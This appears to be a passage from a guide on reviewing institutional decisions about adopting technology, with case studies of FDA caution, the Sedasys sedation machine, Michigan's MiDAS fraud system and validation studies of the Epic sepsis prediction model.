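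In those cases delay benefits the companies that sell the technology, while at the hospital it keeps the technology out. A demand for more evidence can therefore serve either side, and it does not show that the person making it is cautious or acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as a single camp. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, instead of waiting for evidence before making any rules.

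A reviewer can hold an institution to the same principle by checking whether the hospital asked the maker for results from other sites, offered its own records for a test, or set a date for returning to the question. A small hospital may lack the staff for a study, but it can still write to the maker or ask a larger neighbour for its results. If the hospital did none of these things in three years, its request for evidence probably had little to do with the refusal.

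Sometimes no relevant evidence has appeared since the refusal, so the institution has had nothing to respond to. The reviewer can then treat the fifth item, the finding that would change the decision, as a commitment and check later whether the institution keeps it. The institution's past objections may also help. If it objected to electronic prescribing ten years ago on grounds that later studies answered, the reviewer can find out how long the objection lasted after those studies appeared.

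## Checking who pays for each kind of mistake

An institution may ignore good evidence because the people who decide would gain little from a useful tool and could lose a lot from a harmful one. It may also eagerly adopt a poor tool because the people who decide won't be the ones harmed by its errors. In either case, the decision may have little to do with whether the tool works, so the reviewer should work out who would be worse off if the institution used a harmful tool, and who would be worse off if it went without a useful one.

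In the imagined hospital, a harmful triage tool could lead to a death, an inquiry and questions about who signed the contract. If the committee refused a useful tool, nobody would ask it to explain the patients nurses continued to overlook.

### The regulator's asymmetry

Critics of drug regulation have long described the same imbalance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a useless or harmful drug, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that the FDA suffers more for the first mistake. Newspapers can name some of the victims of a bad drug and blame the agency, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". Writers at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that also favours free markets, say fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that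 products will do no harm.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution. Congress had required drug makers in 1962 to prove that their products worked. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. But comparing the years before and after a law cannot fully separate its effect from other changes in the industry.

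In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated how strict the FDA would be if it counted both the harm from approving ineffective drugs and the harm from rejecting effective ones. Researchers usually design a drug trial so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one has about a 20% chance of failing. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harm to patients from each error, using US data on the death and disability each disease causes, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

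For pancreatic cancer, the best pass mark gave an ineffective drug a 27.9% chance of approval, compared with 2.5% under the usual standard. Only 1% of patients with the most advanced stage survive for five years, so trying a useless drug does them little harm compared with missing one that works. The best pass mark gave a chance of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual standard. The later version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

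FEE's commentary praises the 2015 paper and calls the FDA "far too conservative", but the paper's calculations support that description only for some diseases. They also suggest that fear of blame is not the whole explanation, because it should make the FDA too strict about every disease. A single pass mark that is too strict for one cancer and too lenient for another looks more like habit. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the usual figures came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

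Fast approval also has visible harms. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that drugs with severe side effects have reached the American and European markets even under current standards. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor could not tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular patient's heart attack.

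The asymmetry in blame is weaker than its critics suggest, because a bad product's victims can also be hard to identify. If a triage tool ranks a few additional ill patients too low, each of them will look like someone a busy nurse might have missed. A hospital can therefore escape blame for using a bad tool as well as for refusing a good one, unless it counts the errors.

### Liability and custom

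American courts have traditionally defined the standard of care in malpractice cases largely by what competent doctors customarily do, though many states now define it by what a reasonable doctor would have done. A doctor who follows custom can call colleagues to testify that they would have done the same, while one who departs from it on the advice of software has to justify the departure. As long as few hospitals use a tool, declining it is therefore easier to defend, even if the tool is better than current practice, and the custom won't change if every hospital waits for the others.

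Evidence from experiments with mock jurors is more mixed. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants held the doctor less liable for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and providing standard care instead gave no similar protection. Providing standard care may therefore protect doctors less than they expect.

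In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it than if the radiologist had used no AI. This supports the hospital lawyer's worry about ignored alerts, but the hospital bears the cost of being sued, and the risk of a lawsuit doesn't show that patients would be worse off with the tool.

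Custom also affects how much people regret their own decisions. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee sees that colleagues, or a superior, usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst, then follows or breaks with that practice, and the client is always disappointed. Participants reported more regret when the employee had broken with the usual practice and when the employee had chosen AI, but choosing AI added less regret where using it was normal. They also blamed technology less than they blamed a human adviser, which left more of the blame with the person who had chosen it.

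The study measured regret in an imagined case with a bad outcome, so it cannot show how much regret influences a real committee. It does suggest that an objection based on fear of standing out should fade when neighbouring hospitals adopt the tool, even if no new study appears, and a reviewer can look for this. A small hospital might reasonably treat its neighbours' adoption as evidence, but then it should be able to say what the neighbours learned.

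Fear of legal trouble can also reduce adoption without any change in the law. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* describes an experiment by Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb, who showed randomly chosen groups of American managers one of four kinds of information:

- a proposed general law on AI
- regulation by the agency responsible for their industry
- data privacy law
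- a reminder that existing law, including the law on negligence, already applied to AI

The managers then said in how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI in the following year, and the average was about 3.4. All four kinds of information lowered the number and made managers attach more importance to safety. This included the reminder, which contained no information about new rules or how well AI works. The tension between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms, and it appeared in health care and retail but not in the car and transport industries.

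The managers reported only what they intended to do, and the drop in adoption is not necessarily a bias. Liability makes firms pay for harm they would otherwise leave to their customers, so a manager who adopts less AI after remembering it may be judging the costs better. When a committee cites legal risk, the reviewer should find out whether it has named a particular harm and who would suffer it. If the committee mentions only a lawsuit, it may be acting to protect itself.

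### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sedated patients with propofol for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies (examinations of the gullet and stomach). Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but its American label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Without an anaesthesiologist or a nurse trained in anaesthesia, a gastroenterologist would usually have a nurse give an opioid and midazolam, which wears off more slowly than propofol. Sedasys monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient could respond to a prompt. It reduced or stopped the drug when oxygen or breathing fell too low. These safeguards were meant to let an ordinary endoscopy team use propofol.

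Anaesthesiologists stood to lose a lot of income to Sedasys, a sedation machine. According to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015), their fees could add up to $2,000 for a colonoscopy, while Sedasys cost $150 to $200 each time. One study put American spending on anaesthesia services for colonoscopies at $1.1 billion in 2009. Anaesthesiologists lobbied against the machine for years, arguing that it could not match their skills or handle an emergency.

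Their society also objected to a lack of safety data, limits on what the machine could measure, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the main evidence on these points, a 2007 trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites. The researchers randomly assigned patients to Sedasys or to midazolam and an opioid given by a nurse. A gastroenterologist directed the sedation in both groups, and none of the nurses had training in general anaesthesia.

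| | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| **Low oxygen during colonoscopy** | 5% | 15% |
| **Low oxygen during upper endoscopy** | 12% | 17% |
| **Average recovery time after colonoscopy** | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| **Deeper sedation than intended, both procedures** | 2.4% (12 of 496) | 1.0% (5 of 504) |

Low oxygen here means a blood oxygen level below 90% for more than 15 seconds. On the trial's main measure, which combined the number, length and depth of these episodes, Sedasys did better in colonoscopy. In upper endoscopy, the difference could have been due to chance. Deeper sedation than intended was more than twice as common with Sedasys, which supports the anaesthesiologists' worry about loss of consciousness. But with only 17 cases in all, two equally safe methods would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten.

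The company had a stake too, so its trial needed the same scrutiny. Doctors chose the doses for the comparison group, and 20% of the colonoscopy patients in that group received more midazolam than the label recommends in a single dose. This could have made Sedasys look better than it was. When the analysts left those patients out, Sedasys still did better on the main measure.

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to approve the machine with conditions, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. The agency was worried about deep sedation, and nobody had tested whether the company's training would prepare ordinary endoscopy staff to handle it. The anaesthesiologists had fees to protect and the FDA did not, so the FDA's concern on this point is stronger evidence than theirs, although the agency also had a reason to avoid being blamed if the machine harmed patients.

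The FDA also asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, which the company said the agency had never suggested before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review. The 2007 trial had used the right comparator for patients at hospitals like ProMedica Toledo in Ohio, where anaesthesiologists were scarce and the gastroenterologist usually relied on drugs such as midazolam. But it offered no comparison for patients who would otherwise have received propofol from an anaesthesiologist.

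The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for healthier adults, provided that users had special training and that an anaesthesia professional was on site for emergencies. It also required two further studies. One would follow 7,430 patients to test whether anaesthesia professionals had to step in no more than once in 1,000 cases. The on-site requirement therefore had a stated test, and a good result could have led the FDA to lift it.

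The anaesthesiologists' conduct is harder to explain by evidence alone. The 2013 approval rested on the same 2007 trial as the 2010 rejection, with new restrictions and training added. As approval began to look certain, their professional body dropped its outright opposition and pushed for restrictive guidelines. It might have done so out of sincere fear for patients or to protect its members' fees. Income probably helps explain how long and hard the profession fought, while the trial explains why part of its argument succeeded.

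By May 2015 only four American hospitals were using Sedasys, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. According to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary, cites anaesthesiologists' opposition, the narrow range of procedures and the lack of financial benefit for most hospitals. The on-site requirement probably contributed, since a hospital that must keep an anaesthesia professional available saves less with the machine. None of these reasons is a finding that Sedasys harmed patients, so the withdrawal did not confirm the safety objection.

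### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had incentives to adopt the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). State auditors had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, and that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency wanted software that would settle as many claims as possible without staff.

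MiDAS followed fixed rules written by people. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes how claimants could receive a fraud finding for failing to return a questionnaire or for picking certain multiple-choice answers. But people fail to return forms for many reasons, including never receiving them. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large penalties.

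Those penalties were the highest in the country, at 400% of the benefits received, according to an opinion piece from Michigan Public (2017). The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. Some of that growth may have come before MiDAS started in October 2013, and some of the money came from real fraud. The figures show that the agency collected money from its errors while claimants paid for them, but they don't prove that officials wanted false accusations. The state seized tax refunds and wages, and some families went bankrupt or lost their homes.

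Reviews later found most of the accusations wrong, but the share depends on the cases counted. The state first checked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports. The final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

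| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer alone** | 40,195 | 85% |
| **Computer, then an investigator** | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency withdrew about 70% of the fraud accusations overall. Of those the computer made alone, 15% were correct. Most of the people the agency cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The software could find overpayments, but it treated them as evidence of dishonesty.

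Human checking helped, but not enough to make the findings reliable. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped. Still, the agency punished people even though its own investigators were wrong in 44% of cases, and better software alone would not have solved that problem.

The courts ruled that the state could be made to pay for some of its errors, but only years later. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested, but it took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings void and returned the money. He and others sued. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair process. It did not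 decide whether their allegations were true.

The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, in addition to the refunds the agency had already paid. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that an appeals court in a separate federal case sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not face a jury. The public treasury paid for the settlement, and the officials who had chosen and run the system did not have to pay damages in the federal case.

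In 2013, before the 85% figure could be known, a reviewer could have seen that the rules treated silence as fraud, that nobody checked the results, and that the agency kept the penalties. An employee who asked for a trial run then would have had good reasons, whatever happened later.

### Listing the costs and discounting the reasons

The reviewer can put these costs in a table with one column for each mistake. Including people who have no say in the decision matters most, because they are the easiest to forget:

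| | Using a harmful tool | Going without a useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Triage tool** | Patients whom it ranks too low; the hospital, if anyone traces the error | Patients whom nurses miss, who never learn of the tool |
| **Sedasys** | Patients sedated too deeply; the doctor, hospital and FDA, through blame | Patients with more low oxygen and slower recovery; whoever pays the higher fees. Anaesthesiologists keep the work |
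| **MiDAS** | Claimants, at once; the state, years later. The agency collects penalties | The state, through overpayments that it fails to find |

The reviewer then compares the table with the list of people who gave reasons. The larger a person's stake in the answer, the less weight their unsupported opinion deserves. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a machine is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an independent expert who objects to 90% of unsafe machines and 10% of safe ones objects to this one, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 90%. If the objection comes instead from a society whose members would lose work, and which objects to 95% of unsafe machines and 60% of safe ones, the probability rises only to about 61%. If that society endorsed the machine, the probability would fall to about 11%, because the society would rarely endorse an unsafe machine.

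Nobody knows these percentages for a real society, but the example shows why a stake reduces the weight of an objection without eliminating it. It also shows why a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight. Sellers' claims should also get less weight when the seller has a stake. IBM profited from hospitals' confidence in Watson for Oncology, and a Johnson & Johnson executive said that Sedasys removed the need for an anaesthesiologist to take part, although the FDA still required an anaesthesia professional on site.

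The discount applies only to claims the reviewer has to take on trust. Anyone can check against the trial that 12 of 496 patients were too deeply sedated, so it doesn't matter whether an anaesthesiologist or a salesperson reports it. An interested party may be the best source of such facts, because it has the expertise and the motive to look for them. But it also has a motive to leave out facts that don't help its case, such as the much lower rate of low oxygen with Sedasys in colonoscopy. The reviewer should look for those facts in the other side's evidence.

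Where possible, the institution can remove a person's stake in the decision and see whether their position changes. A maker might agree to cover legal claims arising from its triage tool, which would leave the hospital's lawyer with less to fear. If the head of intensive care still objects that nobody has tested the tool on her patients, the offer hasn't addressed her concern. An agency in Michigan's position could send the penalties to a fund it doesn't control, then ask its managers whether they still want the software to decide cases without staff.

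## Checking performance locally: the Epic sepsis model

A hospital that can test a tool on its own patients doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model this way after hundreds of American hospitals had begun using it, and found it much less accurate than Epic's figures suggested. Epic and the researchers had counted different patients as having sepsis and had dated its onset differently.

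Sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year, and early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat can look like those of other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early, so a warning a few hours before the staff notice anything could save lives. Hospitals also want to do well on sepsis because federal agencies judge them on it.

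Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, its developers used 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. They fitted a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives a weight to each fact about a patient, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that the formula relies less on chance patterns in the data. The model recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes, and staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic told customers that the model's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83.

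### Michigan's test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by criteria that federal health agencies use and ignored scores that came after its onset. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold, the published figures give these results:

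| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to examine 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

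The researchers also compared the model with current practice, using timely antibiotics as the sign that doctors had recognised sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183. That is one patient for every 38 alerts, and 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

### How labels and timing change a score

A sepsis prediction model is trained on past cases labelled as sepsis or not, with a time of onset for each. Epic took its labels from hospital bills and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, objected that departments and hospitals bill differently, and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.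 A case that nobody recognised might never appear on a bill, so a model meant to help doctors find patients they would overlook was trained mainly on cases they had already recognised.

Singh also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. That makes Epic's figure more dangerous for a buyer, since a hospital that used Epic's definitions to test the model on its own patients could have got a similar figure.

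The timing of alerts can also make the model look more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The model uses medication data, so the order raises the patient's score and triggers an alert at three. At five, the patient's records meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An analyst who accepts any alert before five will credit the model with a warning two hours early, although the doctor acted an hour before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's input data already contains information about the answer.

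To measure the effect, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and scored the first version three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, until the patient left** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
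| **Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Those that also came before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The relevant orders were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of seriously ill patients. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria, so the model's warnings tended to come after a clinician had begun to act. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the model's accuracy before that point to a coin toss.

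The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may overstate the model's dependence on doctors, because any model has less data early in a stay. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when staff placed the first relevant order and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Scarce early data probably explain much of the drop in the Epic model's AUROC, and its use of doctors' decisions may explain the rest.

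### Epic's reply

In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, an Epic spokesperson said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The number is right, but the spokesperson did not mention that finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts.

The spokesperson also said that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". Kamran and colleagues report that a hospital committee chose the threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more.

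Epic also said that hospitals need to fine-tune the model before they use it. That is reasonable advice, but the first version had fixed weights. A hospital could adjust the threshold and decide how staff should respond to alerts. Neither change would improve the model's ranking of patients.

Epic said that customers could see the model's full formula and inputs, along with information about its training. If so, a hospital's analysts could have noticed before switching the model on that it used antibiotics to predict sepsis, which doctors treat with antibiotics.

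Epic had a better argument when it compared its model with the simpler scores many hospitals already used, such as SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that Epic's model had flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS and caught more of those with sepsis. This result came from Epic's own analysis, so a buyer should check it, but SIRS is the right comparison for a hospital that would otherwise keep using it.

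The strongest evidence for the first version comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied 598 emergency patients between August and December 2019. The model's warning appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist for one group, while the researchers silenced it for the other (Contagion, *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*).

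| | Warning shown | Warning silenced |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 285 | 313 |
| **Median time to antibiotics** | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| **Median days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28** | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Tarabichi told Contagion that Michigan had tested how well the model performs, while his team had tested whether physicians do better with it. The distinction matters because a doctor in a crowded department may already suspect sepsis and still be slow to order the drug, so a warning that adds no new information could still help by reminding her or alerting the pharmacist. But the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the pharmacist, so a hospital that installs the alert without involving its pharmacists shouldn't expect the same result.

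The hospitals also had different patients. Researchers tested the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals and found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. They suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill. Michigan's hospital takes many such patients, so a committee there could have had good reason to turn the model off even if one in Cleveland had good reason to keep it.

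### The second version

Epic replaced the formula in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data before clinical use. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

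Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan's. All four had trained it on their own past patients. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
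|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encounters with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Specificity** | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Score needed for an alert** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Although an AUROC of 0.82 is much higher than 0.63, Michigan's nurses may not notice much difference in the alerts. Of every 1,000 encounters there, 41 involve sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the model flags about 25 and misses 16. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or about 163. Staff therefore receive 188 alerts, of which 25 (13%) are real. The 2021 results give about 22 true and 159 false alerts per 1,000 stays.

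The improvement is in missed cases, which fell from 44 per 1,000 stays to 16. Some of that fall reflects differences between the studies, because the later one defined sepsis differently and included emergency patients who were never admitted. For a fairer comparison, Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first version in the background on the same patients. That version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% for the second version, which did better in every system.

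MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The table also shows why a hospital can't use another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch that many.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. A hospital whose laboratory returns blood counts quickly would exclude fewer patients.

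The second version depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in each system. Live alerts could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, because patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order both. But sepsis rates didn't rise after the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small.

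Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, avoided the problem by running the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. In this trial of 198,494 encounters, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same predictions:

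| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SEP-1** | Federal reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| **Sepsis-3** | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| **Adult Sepsis Event** | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A salesperson could accurately quote 0.94 and a sceptic 0.85 for the same model on the same patients. A committee should choose the definition of sepsis that fits its purpose before it sees the scores. A hospital that wants to treat patients sooner might use Sepsis-3, on which Epic trained the model, but one that mainly wants better federal quality ratings would need results for SEP-1.

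Dutta and colleagues also found that the model's warnings came a median of 3.4 hours before sepsis began, as defined by Sepsis-3, at a threshold that flagged 21% of all encounters. About one in nine of those alerts was correct. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, fewer than half of the alerts were correct. The researchers knew of only one study suggesting that Epic's model had reduced deaths. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis, but a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved. No one has yet shown whether the second version of the model saves lives.

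### Scoring by stay or by prediction

All the AUROCs for the second version so far are calculated per hospital stay or emergency department visit. The researchers usually take the highest score each patient received before sepsis began, or before leaving if it never did, and check whether patients with sepsis had higher scores. Nurses, however, respond to the model one alert at a time.

Suppose a man arrives with pneumonia and develops sepsis four days later. The model scores him every 15 minutes, or 384 times, and his score stays above the alert threshold from the start. An analyst who evaluates the model by hospital stay records one success. But if an alert is meant to warn of sepsis within eight hours, only the last 32 scores were right. The other 352 were false alarms, which the analysis doesn't count. A woman with a sprained ankle goes home after four hours, so the model has only 16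 chances to flag her wrongly, and she is easy to tell apart from the man with pneumonia.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at three hospitals in and around Boston. They used 31,951 stays from 2024, during which the second version was running silently. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of almost seven days, compared with less than five hours for the others.

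The researchers first scored the model by stay. They then went through the stays hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. This compares patients at the same point in their stay, so by the second day the woman with the sprained ankle is no longer there to make the task easy. They averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients:

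| | By stay | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 14.5% | 4% |
| **False alerts for each true one** | 6 | 24 |

Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one appears, to spare staff from repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute that followed could hide the alert that came just before the illness.

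Other hospitals saw smaller drops. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell from 0.89 by stay to 0.84 by prediction. In the four systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, it was 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction when they looked 12 hours ahead. Those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, while the Boston group had used Epic's general version. The groups also combined predictions differently, so it isn't clear how much of the larger drop came from the lack of local training and how much from the method. Tuttle and colleagues accept that scoring by prediction also has a weakness, because the result depends on how far ahead the analyst looks.

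The better unit depends on what staff will do with an alert. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the relevant figure from Wong, Currey and colleagues is four to eight alerts per sepsis case. If it interrupts a nurse, who must decide whether sepsis is likely in the next 12 hours, the figure is 21 to 35. A committee could reasonably approve the second version of the model for the watch list but not for interrupting nurses.

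### Old doubts and old tools

If a hospital declined the first version in 2019 because nobody had tested it well enough on patients like its own, its objection was warranted. Two years later, in the Michigan study, Wong, Otles and colleagues wrote that nobody had adequately evaluated the model despite its widespread use. The results at Michigan supported the objection, though those in Cleveland did so less clearly.

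That objection doesn't apply to the second version, which uses a different method and different labels and is trained locally. A committee that rejects it in 2026 because "the Epic model scored 0.63" is relying on a test of a different product. Stronger objections would be that about seven in eight alerts at Michigan are false, that the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, or that nobody has shown that it reduces deaths. A hospital could investigate the first two with its own records.

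Familiarity can also keep a poor tool in use. Epic released the second version in November 2022. Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, 125 health care organisations were still running the first version and 78 the second. By August, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first. Michigan's hospital used the first version for its alerts until November 2024, more than three years after Michigan researchers published their criticism.

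Harris Health, a public system in Houston, switched on the first version of the model in December 2022, a month after its successor came out. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7%, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients with sepsis who set off an alert, half the alerts came after the illness had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

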